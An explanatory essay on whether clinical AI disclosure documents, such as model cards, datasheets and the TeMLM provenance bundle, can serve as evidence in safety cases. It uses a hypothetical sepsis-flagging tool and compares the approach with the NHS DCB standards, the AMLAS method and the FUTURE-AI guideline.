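# Transparency documentation as safety-case evidence for clinical AI

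## What disclosure documents and safety cases are

Clinical AI is software that learns from patient data and helps clinicians with diagnosis, treatment or record-keeping. Its developers often publish disclosure documents that describe how they built and tested the system and what they intend it for. The best known kind is the model card, a short account of a single trained model. A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety engineers have used safety cases since the 1960s.

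The two traditions have now met in medicine, where people disagree about whether a model card is an appendix to a clinical AI system or part of the proof that the system is safe. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of the proof, a view others dispute on several grounds. If it is, a blank field does more than inconvenience the reader. It leaves the proof incomplete, and somebody ought to hold back the release until the developer fills it.

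In a hypothetical example, a company builds a tool that reads doctors' and nurses' notes about ward patients and flags those who probably have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company trains the tool on notes from Hospital A, using the diagnosis codes that the hospital's billing office assigned after discharge to determine which patients had sepsis. The tool does well on notes the company held back from training, and the company offers it to Hospital B, where the patients are older and the nurses use different note templates. Hospital B receives the software and a model card, and has to decide whether to switch the tool on.

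### Safety cases and hazard logs

The usual definition of a safety case comes from British defence. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a Ministry of Defence procedure, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for using the sepsis tool at Hospital A would therefore not cover its use at Hospital B.

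Accidents did much to spread the use of safety cases. The UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957 (Sujan and Habli, 2021, *Safety cases for digital health innovations*). Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform explosion in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham rail accident of the same period. Civil aviation, defence and carmaking also use them. Medicine adopted them late. The US Food and Drug Administration first recommended them in 2010, in draft guidance for makers of infusion pumps, and England's health service now asks for them under its own standards for health software.

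Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a dataset or a test result. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the company claims that ward staff at Hospital B will miss fewer cases of sepsis with the tool than they miss now, and offers as evidence a test in which the tool caught 85 of 100 cases at Hospital A. The company must then argue that a result from Hospital A's notes holds for Hospital B's, and that a flag on a screen leads somebody to treat the patient sooner.

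Safety cases sometimes leave out the reasoning that connects the evidence to a claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published safety-case outline for highly capable general-purpose AI. It claims that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. Sujan and Habli compare a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, where researchers explain what their results support and where the results fall short.

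Complying with a checklist is a different way to claim safety from making a safety case. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, contrast two kinds of regulation. Under a prescriptive regime, the regulator writes detailed technical requirements and the manufacturer claims safety by meeting them. Under a goal-based regime, the regulator sets goals and leaves the manufacturer to show it has met them. British safety-case regimes usually add a duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator has to consider every reasonable way of lowering a risk, including ways not in any standard.

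Prescriptive, checklist-style standards distil past experience. Sujan and Habli accept that they work well for established, well-understood systems, but they go out of date where technology moves fast. More than a thousand standards cover medical devices, and many deal with a single hazard such as electrical safety. The company behind the sepsis tool could meet every applicable standard without considering what happens when the alert appears on a screen that the night staff rarely open.

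A safety case can also merely rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety." They recommend starting the argument while engineers are still designing the system and revising it until the system goes out of service. They draw a comparison with an aircraft engine, which is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one step among many.

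That view leaves room for disclosure documents, which mostly record development. The ASEMS Online procedure also accepts factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information as evidence, as long as the project preserves it in a traceable way. This definition does not exclude model cards. But the procedure also requires evidence that the usual model card has no field for, including evidence of the competence of staff in key safety roles and the soundness of the analysis used to derive the safety requirements.

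AI makes a safety case harder to write, because classical safety cases rely on engineers being able to specify a system and then freeze it. Lee and colleagues observe that developers of modern AI discover much of what a model can do only after training and often test it without a settled right answer, and that a supplier may change the underlying model outside the owner's control. The sepsis tool lacks a settled right answer because a billing code is only a rough sign that a patient had sepsis.

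Much of the raw material for a safety case sits in the hazard log, a maintained list of the ways a system could harm patients, with the controls for each. Suppliers who follow NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements must trace every hazard from its detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, and must use version control or timestamps so that a reviewer can follow the updates. An entry for the sepsis tool might run as follows:

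- **Hazard:** the tool stays silent about a patient with sepsis, because the nurse recorded the fever in a template field that the tool does not read.
- **Control:** nurses continue their routine observation rounds whether or not the tool raises a flag.
- **Monitoring:** a monthly count of sepsis cases for which no flag appeared.

Hazards of this kind can arise without a technical fault. Sujan and Habli give the example of smart infusion pumps, which use digital drug libraries. Doctors may mistake a drug's concentration because hospitals have not standardised the libraries, even though every pump works as its maker intended.

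### Model cards, datasheets and provenance records

Two of the standard disclosure documents date from 2018. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues) proposed the model card, and *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues) proposed the datasheet.

A model card covers a trained model's intended use, performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues gave it nine sections and intended it to run one or two pages. Its fields include the model version, the out-of-scope uses and the decision threshold, which for the sepsis tool is the score above which it flags a patient. They also asked developers to break down performance by group, for instance by age and sex together, because a good average can hide poor results for some patients. The version field matters because a card written for one version can mislead users of another. In one of their examples, the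 first version of a toxic-comment classifier performed poorly on several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated such terms more evenly.

Mitchell and colleagues meant the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. The safety judgement is therefore made outside the card, which they did not offer as proof of safety. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and recommended other checks alongside it, such as third-party audits. The card most resembles a hazard log in the section that prompts developers to list risks and mitigations, but it does not require them to pair each risk with a control or to monitor whether the control works.

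Clinical model cards have since grown beyond two pages. Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026), in *AID-RT*, published a radiotherapy model card with 198 fields, 131 of them required. The card includes a version number and a summary of changes, so a hospital can see when a developer has added a newly discovered limitation. Despite its length, the card is not meant to fulfil or replace any regulatory document.

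A datasheet is a disclosure document about a dataset, covering its sources, collection, labels and limits. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a set of questions, such as whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, how representative it is, whether it contains errors or noise, and whether anyone could identify individuals from it, directly or in combination with other data. For Hospital A's notes, a candid answer to the question about errors or noise would mention the billing codes.

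Gebru and colleagues wanted people to write the answers in a datasheet without automation, partly to make dataset creators reflect on their choices. They stated that datasheets are not a tool for provenance or version tracking, and that nobody should take them as verification or proof of a dataset's composition. Using a datasheet as safety evidence goes beyond what they claimed for it.

A provenance record, which logs the steps, inputs and responsible parties that produced a dataset, model or test result, supplies some of what they left out. The web standards body W3C published a general scheme for such records, *PROV-DM*, which defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. Imanov and colleagues apply the scheme to clinical text. A version of the dataset is an entity, the job that removes patients' names is an activity, and the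 team member or automated service responsible for the job is an agent.

For that job, their record has fields for the version of the method, the share of notes that a person reviewed by hand, and a hash of the output. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Another entry shows whether the developer split the notes into training and test data by patient or by hospital visit. With a record like this, Hospital B could compute the hash of the model file it received and check that it matches the hash of the model the company tested.

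### Interpretability, reproducibility and fitness for deployment

Imanov and colleagues write that transparency mechanisms determine whether results are "interpretable, reproducible, and fit for deployment". A tool can have one of these properties without the others.

Interpretability is whether a person can tell why the model gave a particular output. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, describe the difficulty with deep neural networks, which people call black boxes because their inner workings are so hard to follow. Disclosure does not remove this difficulty. A doctor at Hospital B could read a flawless account of how the company trained the sepsis tool and still not know why it flagged the patient in bed 12.

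A finding is reproducible if others can get the same result. Documents help more directly here, because an outside team needs to know which data, code and settings to use. But a reproducible result can still be wrong. If near-copies of the same notes appear in both the training data and the test data, everyone who reruns the test will get the same inflated score.

A system is fit for deployment if it is safe and useful enough for a particular clinical setting, staff and patient population. Research on software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest shows that a reproducible result may not establish this. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues recount that a Danish study of past calls found such software more accurate and faster than human call handlers, and that a Swedish study confirmed the findings. In a later Danish trial, the software again recognised cardiac arrest better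 than the handlers did, but handlers who had its help did not improve significantly. The trial did not investigate why. Sujan and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have reduced the handlers' confidence in the software, or that these handlers were already so good that they had little room to improve.

Explanations would not necessarily have closed that gap. According to the evidence collected in *From model failure to system harm*, explanations alone do not ensure that clinicians rely on a system's advice to the right degree. A system can also stop being fit for use while its software stays the same. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* notes that when an AI agent acts on its own over the course of a patient's care, leaving decisions to it may become inappropriate as the patient's condition changes. A new note template at Hospital B could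 have a similar effect on the sepsis tool, even though the model card would still be accurate. Imanov and colleagues themselves call for validation on real clinical data before anyone deploys a model.

### Four answers

There are four main views of what disclosure documents are for. Imanov and colleagues hold that they are part of the safety case, provided that developers version them, tie them to recorded events in the history of the data and model, and check them against measurable targets. The second view, which follows from Sujan and Habli's account of safety cases, is that a disclosure document supports a safety claim only once someone has written an explicit argument connecting the two. The third view is that disclosures are labels that help people choose and use a product. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) designed such a label for heart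 patients, modelled partly on drug labels. The fourth view is that governments should not require disclosure, because it costs developers and hospitals more than it returns in safety.

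## The proposal to treat disclosures as safety evidence

The case for counting disclosure documents as safety evidence starts from a complaint about peer review. Imanov and colleagues, who all belong to the TeMLM Foundation, write that reviewers of clinical language software often cannot verify basic facts, such as whether the developer split the notes by patient, whether the labels stayed stable, whether anyone checked the removal of patients' names beyond running a tool, or whether test material got into the training data. A developer can cover each point in a sentence, which the reviewer has to take on trust. In January 2026, Imanov and colleagues proposed a remedy called TeMLM (Transparent Explainable Medical Language Models), a set of documents that a developer releases with a model.

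### The argument in steps

Imanov and colleagues make their argument in pieces across the paper. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. A claim that a clinical AI system is safe needs evidence that people other than the developer can check.
2. Much of that evidence is about the data and the testing.
3. Nobody can check a document about data and testing if it has no date or version, or if nothing connects it to the training run that produced the released model.
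4. Developers should therefore version their disclosures, bind them to recorded events and measure them.

Clinical AI systems are often difficult for outsiders to check at present. The Swiss university EPFL, announcing its own fully open medical language models, describes most such systems as proprietary, with training data and design choices so well hidden that independent review is "virtually impossible." EPFL was promoting an alternative, and the phrase is a little strong, since a hospital can still test a closed system on its own patients' records. But such a test would not show how the developer arrived at its published results.

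The sepsis tool shows why so much of the evidence concerns data and testing. The company's figure of 85 cases caught out of 100 depends on which patients a billing office counted as cases and which notes the company held back for the test. Hospital B could not learn either fact by examining the software.

Undated and detached documents seem to be common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of how developers document AI models, describes documentation that often stays the same when the model changes and has haphazard or missing version numbers. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cites earlier audits that found documentation incomplete, hard to maintain and poorly versioned. Both studies cover AI in general, and medical device makers may keep better records because they answer to regulators.

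The third step is too strong. Hospital B could run the tool on last year's notes and count the missed cases without reading any documentation. But it could not work out whether the company's own test was sound, or whether the model it tried in March is the one running on the wards in October. The fourth step also goes further than the premises allow. They support versions and bindings, but a document can be dated, bound and checkable without being scored. Imanov and colleagues argue for measuring on the separate ground that a number makes an omission visible and gives somebody a reason to act on it.

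### The datasheet, the card and the provenance record

General-purpose datasheets and model cards neglect four matters that Imanov and colleagues consider important in medicine: the assumptions behind removing patients' identities, how clinical labels are produced, why information is missing from records, and how a model in use is overseen and updated. TeMLM adapts both documents to cover them and adds a provenance record.

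The TeMLM datasheet has eight sections, running from the dataset's purpose to its maintenance, and each field is mandatory, recommended or optional. For each practical choice, such as filtering out short notes, the developer should report what it measured, how it measured it and what it still does not know. If a tool is known to miss some identifiers when removing them from templated discharge summaries, the developer should name that type of note and give its plan for checking samples by hand.

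Similarly, a developer whose labels are stand-ins, like the billing codes, should justify them and plan to repeat the main experiments using a different definition of the label. For instance, the company might have two doctors reread a few hundred notes, then check whether the tool still does well against their diagnoses.

The datasheet also distinguishes between information that a form has no field for and information missing because nobody filled in the field. The difference matters because a model can learn the habits of the people keeping the records instead of learning about the patient. If nurses write more about patients who worry them, a sepsis tool could do well on Hospital A's notes by responding to how much they wrote, then fail on a ward where nurses write the same amount about everyone.

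The TeMLM card covers the model. Its main addition to the ordinary model card is a "clinical boundary" section, where the developer states who should use the model, at what point in their work, and with what supervision. For the sepsis tool, the developer might write that a ward nurse sees the flag, a doctor decides on treatment, and no one skips an observation round because the tool hasn't flagged a patient. The card also requires confidence intervals (ranges that show how uncertain a result is) for the main performance figures. For models that write text, it calls for an audit of invented statements, omissions and clinically unsafe summaries. It also has a field for an update policy, so that a hospital knows when the developer will retrain the model and how the hospital will be told.

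The provenance record logs eight types of event, from extracting notes from a hospital's system to releasing the finished model, and covers versions of the data, the code and the model. Every model file the card mentions should match an entry in the record. A reviewer could then find out which version of the dataset produced the test set, or what changed between two versions of a model when the newer one performed worse.

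Five principles guide the design:

- **Auditability:** a reader can trace every claim about the data or the model's behaviour to a logged event or a file.
- **Reusability with constraints:** the documents set out permitted uses, restrictions and assumptions.
- **Minimal burden, maximal coverage:** real teams can fill in the required fields, and the fields cover the common failures.
- **Human and machine readability:** people can read the documents and software can process them.
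- **Metrics-driven gating:** measurements of transparency decide whether a release is ready.

The argument depends mostly on auditability, which is easier to achieve for some entries than for others. A log of the training run can support the statement that the company split its notes by patient, but not a statement in the clinical boundary section that a doctor will review each flag, because that review depends on what ward staff do after the release.

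### Release gates and the release bundle

Imanov and colleagues propose six measurements for deciding whether a release is ready. The developer computes them for each version of the dataset and tracks them over time.

| Release metric | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Documentation completeness | To show how many required fields are still blank |
| Residual privacy risk | To estimate how many identifiers remain after their removal |
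| Missingness profile | To show where records have gaps and whether the gaps follow a pattern |
| Annotation reliability | To show how far the people who labelled the data agreed |
| Leakage risk | To find overlap between training and test data |
| Drift sensitivity | To show how much the data change over time or between sites |

The proposal also recommends conditions for release. The developer should fill in every mandatory field, explain what it treats as identifying information and check a sample of notes by hand, split clinical notes by patient, report agreement among human labellers, and have a plan for monitoring the model in its intended use. Only the condition about mandatory fields has a numerical threshold, 100 percent. The rest require the developer to do or report something. A company whose labellers agreed on barely half the cases would meet the condition on agreement by publishing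 that figure. The conditions therefore mostly test whether the developer has disclosed a weakness, and someone else still has to decide whether it is tolerable.

Under the proposal, a fall in documentation quality should block a release until the developer restores the missing disclosures. Suppose a company adds notes from a second hospital to build version 4 of its dataset, and nobody records how that hospital assigned its diagnoses. The labelling field for version 4 is blank, so the completeness score drops and the new model's release is blocked. Software engineers similarly hold back a release when a change breaks a test that used to pass. However, Imanov and colleagues don't give anyone outside the company the power to enforce the block, so a manager facing a deadline could override it.

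If the release goes ahead, the developer assembles a release bundle containing the datasheet and the card (each in human-readable and machine-readable versions), the provenance record, hashes of all the released files and a short summary for reviewers. Automated checks recompute the measurements and compare the hashes with the files. If an engineer has changed a script that prepares the notes without updating the provenance record, the checks should show that the release is inconsistent.

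Clinical notes seldom leave the hospital where they were written, so the bundle has two versions. The public one contains hashes and aggregate statistics. The private one stays inside the institution and adds detailed logs and, where the rules permit, samples of notes for checking privacy and analysing errors. Auditors can inspect private material under an agreement.

This is a sensible compromise, but it weakens the demand for evidence that others can check. With the public bundle, Hospital B could examine the order of the steps, the settings and the reported results of the quality checks, but it could not read Hospital A's notes to check whether the labels were right. For that it would depend on an auditor with access to the private bundle, if such an auditor existed.

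Imanov and colleagues demonstrate the documents on Technetium-I, a collection of 498,000 computer-generated notes describing no real patients, and on a small language model that finds identifiers and assigns diagnosis codes. They describe the model's scores as illustrative placeholders that results from real test runs should replace. The demonstration therefore shows what a completed bundle looks like, but provides no evidence that a bundle would stop an unsafe model from reaching a ward. Imanov and colleagues list the effect of structured documents on review and reuse among the topics for further study.

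### "Transparency theater"

Developers could produce all these documents and be no more open than before. Imanov and colleagues discuss this problem themselves and call it "transparency theater", meaning detailed documentation that is unverified, never updated, or unconnected to the actual training run. It closely resembles the paper safety that Feakins and colleagues criticise in safety cases.

They answer that binding each disclosure to a recorded event makes an outdated account easier to detect, because a card that still describes last year's training data will not match the log of this year's run. They add that measurable gates make omissions harder to hide. For example, a developer has to report overlap between training and test notes at several levels of similarity, so it cannot report only the level that makes the model look best. They claim only that omissions and high-risk conditions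 become "visible and actionable," not that any single measurement guarantees safety.

Most documents probably go stale because busy people change the model and forget to update the card, and an automatic comparison of the card with the log would catch many of these cases. The comparison is less effective against documentation that nobody verifies, which was also part of the criticism. Easier detection helps only if someone looks, and the developer writes both the card and the log. If an employee records a manual check of 500 notes that never took place, the card and the log will still agree.

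Imanov and colleagues call transparency "necessary but not sufficient" for trustworthy medical language models. Explanations of a model's output can persuade people even when they misrepresent how the model works, so the explanations need separate testing. The model's effect on clinical work also has to be measured. In the authors' plan, transparency is the groundwork for both kinds of test.

### Whether documents determine fitness or help people judge it

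That admission is hard to reconcile with the proposal's central claim that disclosure documents "determine" whether results are interpretable, reproducible and fit for deployment. Taken literally, "determine" means that changing the documents would change whether the results have these properties. This is plainly wrong for fitness. If the company rewrote a poor card into an excellent one overnight, the sepsis tool would miss just as many patients at Hospital B the next morning.

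Documentation is closer to being essential for reproducibility, because an outside team cannot repeat even a sound test without knowing how the company divided its notes. It also helps readers interpret test results. A figure like 85 out of 100 means very little without the definition of a case, which the document supplies. It does not help them interpret single outputs, such as the flag on the patient in bed 12.

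*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a review for heart specialists, distinguishes transparent reporting from rigour. Reporting lets readers assess what researchers did and under which assumptions, while rigour depends on the study design, the quality of the data and the validation. Thorough reporting does not fix a badly designed study, although it gives readers a better chance of noticing the flaws. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), similarly treats disclosure as an "accountability input" that other people use in reaching a judgement. NTIA also considers standard, regular disclosure more useful for this purpose than disclosure at the developer's discretion, and this preference favours a fixed set of fields like TeMLM's.

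"Determine" is easier to defend if it is not taken literally, because preparing documents can lead a developer to change a system. A company that must report overlap between its training and test notes has to look for it, and if it finds some, it may well repair the test and discover that the model is worse than it thought. A mandatory field for a rollback plan may prompt someone to write one. Gebru and colleagues hoped for this kind of effect when they asked dataset creators to answer questions by hand. But the effect depends on the developer, who can also report a bad result and leave the system unchanged.

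Good documents let someone judge whether a system is fit, and bad ones can make that judgement impossible. This more modest version of the claim is the defensible one, and it is enough to make the documents evidence in a safety case. Imanov and colleagues come close to it elsewhere in the paper, where they ask developers to state their trade-offs so that reviewers and users can evaluate whether the risks suit the intended application.

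### The missing hazard list

TeMLM supplies neither a safety argument nor a hazard log. The card has fields for known errors, uses to avoid, measures to reduce harm and routes for escalating a problem, all of which would help someone write a hazard log. But it does not require the developer to identify the ways the tool could injure a patient and set a control against each. A company could complete every mandatory field without considering, for example, that a nurse might enter a fever in a template field the tool does not read.

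The omission is deliberate. Imanov and colleagues present the paper as the first in a series and leave incident response and a classification of risks to a companion paper on governance and safety. Other companion papers are to cover tests of explanations and clinical evaluation, including user studies. By December 2026, more than ten months after the first paper, searches had found none of the companion papers.

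The proposal calls the disclosures "part of the safety case", but the other parts don't exist yet. This doesn't refute the proposal, since evidence can exist before the argument that will use it. However, nobody can yet tell whether the TeMLM fields are the ones a safety argument would need. A hospital that wanted to use a TeMLM bundle today would have to identify the hazards itself and then search the bundle for anything relevant to them.

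### Support from the FUTURE-AI guideline

*FUTURE-AI* (2025), a guideline in the medical journal *BMJ*, takes a similar view of documentation and links it to risk management. Over two years, a much larger group of 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on its 30 practices for trustworthy AI in healthcare. The practices fall under six principles, of which the most relevant here is traceability, which means documenting and monitoring a tool from development through to use.

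In a preprint of the guideline, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) list six recommendations for traceability: managing risks, providing documentation, controlling the quality of inputs and outputs, auditing and updating periodically, logging use, and assigning responsibility for governance. The experts rated each recommendation separately for research prototypes and for tools ready for deployment. Documentation is the only one they "highly recommended" for both. This fits the idea that documentation should be part of development from the start. It may also partly be because a prototype has few users to log and little governance to assign, while its developers can always write down what they did.

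Documentation in the guideline also covers more than a model card. It includes a leaflet for patients and clinicians, a technical document (Lekadir and colleagues give model cards as an example), a publication that follows reporting standards, and a risk management file. In that file the developer records each risk with its likelihood, consequences, mitigations and monitoring plan. The risks include human behaviour, such as staff having too little training or using the tool on patients it was not meant for. The file is very nearly a hazard log, and it appears in the same recommendation as the model card. It is the guideline's strongest support for the view that disclosures and safety evidence belong together.

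The support is weaker for the more technical parts of TeMLM. Lekadir and colleagues want developers to maintain their documents and include periodic audits and updates in them, which amounts to a call for some form of versioning. They also recommend logging user actions, AI predictions and clinicians' decisions once a tool is in use. This recommendation does not cover the training run, so it lends no direct support to binding a model card to development events. The guideline's recommendations reflect expert consensus, with less than 5 percent disagreement on any of them. That consensus is a reason to take the practices seriously, but it doesn't show that well-documented tools harm fewer patients.

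The experts also judged third-party clinical evaluation of these tools impractical at scale, especially where resources are short. If they are right, many hospitals will have little besides the developer's account of its tests, which makes the quality of that account more important and the developer's honesty harder to confirm. The guideline still highly recommends that anyone deploying a tool first evaluate it on the local population and in the local workflow. To follow that recommendation, Hospital B would have to run the sepsis tool on its own older patients and note templates, even if the company had sent it a flawless release bundle.

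## The view that evidence needs an explicit safety argument

Safety engineers would begin with a list of hazards, which TeMLM lacks. In their view, a document is evidence only when it supports a stated claim about a stated hazard, so nobody can know which fields a model card needs until the hazards are listed.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a model that DeepMind built to detect acute kidney failure, using records of which 93.6 percent came from men. A datasheet would report that percentage, but a reader might not see it as a problem. If the developers had first written down a requirement that the model work for women, because hospitals would use it on women, the same percentage would have counted as a failure to meet that requirement.

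A reader can test any field in the documentation by asking which safety claims would fail if its entry were different. None of the sepsis tool's claims depend on the type of processor used in training, but several could fail if a sepsis case were defined differently.

### England's two standards

England's health service already asks for explicit safety arguments under two standards, one for manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and one for the organisations that deploy it (DCB0160). Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018. Each requires the manufacturer or deploying organisation to keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who reviews and signs off the work.

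For the sepsis tool, the company would list the hazards, rate the risk of each, add controls and describe the remaining risks in its report. It can't carry out every control itself, since only Hospital B's nurses can keep up the observation rounds. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that the manufacturer must tell the hospital about such "transferred" controls. Hospital B then makes its own assessment, covering local matters such as its note templates and staff training, and decides how much remaining risk to accept on its patients' behalf.

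The English rule also gives the hospital a right to see the manufacturer's safety case report, so it can read the reasoning as well as the results. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, does not give hospitals this right. Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, notes that a manufacturer may keep its ISO 14971 file private as long as it discloses the remaining risks, for example in the manual.

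According to Shahidipour, the two standards cover medical-device software that forms part of a health IT system, but not standalone software. The sepsis tool would probably be covered if it ran inside Hospital B's record system, but it might not be if the same model ran in a separate application, even though a missed case would harm the patient just as much.

NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly because they do not deal adequately with AI. The background paper to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports on 11 focus groups held between January and July 2025. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory and named the governance of AI as a gap. They also thought current compliance checks were too weak.

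NHS England held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The news outlet HTN reported that the survey asked whether other standards should replace the two, and whether they should apply to medical devices. NHS England's next step is to publish a report on the responses and propose revisions.

The revised versions may have more legal force. Health bodies currently have to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers. Suppliers would then be legally required to provide a safety case, and hospitals would depend less on asking the right questions when buying.

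### From a hazard to a requirement for the model

Neither standard explains how to build an argument about a trained model. The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), sets out six stages for doing this, from the hazards of the whole system to the model's deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument about how far the evidence supports the claims. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the method produces.

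In the first stage, the company takes a hazard and works out what the model must do to control it. The sepsis tool, for example, might have to flag a patient with sepsis early enough for treatment to help. The requirement also depends on other safeguards. If nurses will make their rounds whether or not the tool raises a flag, the company can set a slightly lower requirement for the model.

In the second stage, the developer turns this into something measurable. The company might require the tool to flag at least 85 of every 100 patients with sepsis, three hours before a doctor would otherwise have made the diagnosis. It might also require this for patients over 80, and regardless of which template field records the fever. Hawkins and colleagues insist that these requirements concern the outputs that matter for safety and are "not just generic performance measures", because some errors do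 more harm than others. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 may kill someone, while one that reads it as 30 will only hold up the driver behind. Overall accuracy counts these mistakes equally, and it also treats a missed case of sepsis the same as a needless flag.

*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, an NHS supplement to the method, warns that a model can score very well overall while its developer has too few examples of a rare condition to know whether the model recognises it at all.

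The third stage sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Accuracy includes the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which three specialists labelled the images. When the specialists settled their disagreements together instead of by majority vote, the same model's errors fell by 30 percent in relative terms. The developer must also justify the requirements and keep a log of how it assembled the data. If it reuses data from elsewhere, it must explain in the log why they suit the new setting, for example why Hospital A's notes are a fair guide to Hospital B's patients.

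The remaining stages cover training the model, checking it against the requirements on held-out data, and fitting it into the wider system.

Much of this paperwork resembles TeMLM's, and a company that had completed a TeMLM datasheet would have a good start on the AMLAS data log. Under AMLAS, however, developers identify the hazards first and use them to decide what the documents must contain, while TeMLM fixes the fields before hazards are considered. AMLAS is the better guide to what evidence to include, but it takes more work because the developer has to revisit the argument for each new setting, whereas one TeMLM datasheet can serve many hospitals.

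Fixed fields can also reveal hazards nobody had thought of. Hospital B's safety officer might read in the datasheet that Hospital A's nurses record fevers in free text, remember that her own nurses use a template, and add an entry to the hazard log. AMLAS allows for this, since Hawkins and colleagues say that safety assessment should not run only from the top down. A disclosure document can therefore be useful before anyone has written an argument, but at that point it has helped to find a hazard and has not shown that the hazard is under control.

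AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and depends on somebody else having correctly worked out what the whole system needs to be safe. If that earlier work had overlooked the template field, even an impeccable AMLAS argument for the sepsis tool would be worth little. The method also concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. The sepsis tool fits that description, but a model that writes discharge summaries, which TeMLM also covers, fits it less well.

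### A published example: the AI Clinician

The fullest published attempt to apply the method to a clinical AI system also concerns sepsis. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained it with reinforcement learning, a method in which software finds the decisions that earn the most reward. Its reward depended on whether patients were alive after 90 days.

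The system is hard to test because doctors disagree about the right treatment. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on the same system, notes that the balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, avoided this problem by asking which decisions are plainly dangerous. With expert clinicians, they defined four such decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 decision points from a database of intensive care records.

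| Dangerous decision | Times it could have arisen | Share in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

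In three of the four situations, the AI Clinician recommended the dangerous decision less often than doctors had made it. In the third row of the table, where there were few cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision. Over the whole dataset, doctors had made 21,489 dangerous decisions. The original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, which was 12 percent fewer than the doctors.

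The retrained system scored worse on the usual measure, an estimate of the expected reward from its decisions, which fell from 99.5 to 90. Festor and colleagues note that some drop was to be expected because the new scoring deducts points for danger. But a model card that gave only this figure would have made the safer version look worse.

The comparison with doctors may make the software look better than it is. Doctors probably made some of the "dangerous" decisions deliberately, since a patient with bleeding around the brain, for example, may need high blood pressure. The data probably still included some patients near the end of life whom doctors had chosen not to treat aggressively. The researchers also did not measure whether avoiding these decisions saves lives.

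The work is incomplete as a safety argument, and Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself". They did not address AMLAS's stages on data management and testing in the field. They tested the software's recommendations but not how doctors respond to them, and a doctor may follow, ignore or misread a recommendation. Two of them helped to write AMLAS and others had built the AI Clinician, so the study was not an independent test of either.

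### A small argument for the sepsis tool

A safety case for the sepsis tool could begin with the top claim that version 3 of the tool is acceptably safe for flagging possible sepsis on Hospital B's adult wards, where nurses see the flags and doctors decide on treatment. Three hazards threaten this claim. The tool may miss cases, it may raise so many alarms that staff stop looking at them, and it may become outdated as the hospital changes. Each hazard needs at least two sub-claims, one about the software and one about people.

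| Hazard | Sub-claim | Disclosure field that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | The tool flags at least 85 of every 100 patients with sepsis | Model card: performance by patient group, decision threshold. Datasheet: definition of a case |
| Missed cases | Nurses keep up their rounds when the tool is silent | None |
| Alarm overload | The wards can handle the number of false flags | Model card: false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold |
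| Alarm overload | Nurses respond to a flag within an hour | None |
| Outdated model | The version on the wards is the one the company tested | Model card: version. Provenance record: hash of the model file |
| Outdated model | Somebody notices if the tool gets worse, and can switch it off | Model card: update policy, in part |

The fields in the first row describe Hospital A. The safest way to find out whether they hold for Hospital B is to run the tool silently on its notes before anyone acts on the flags.

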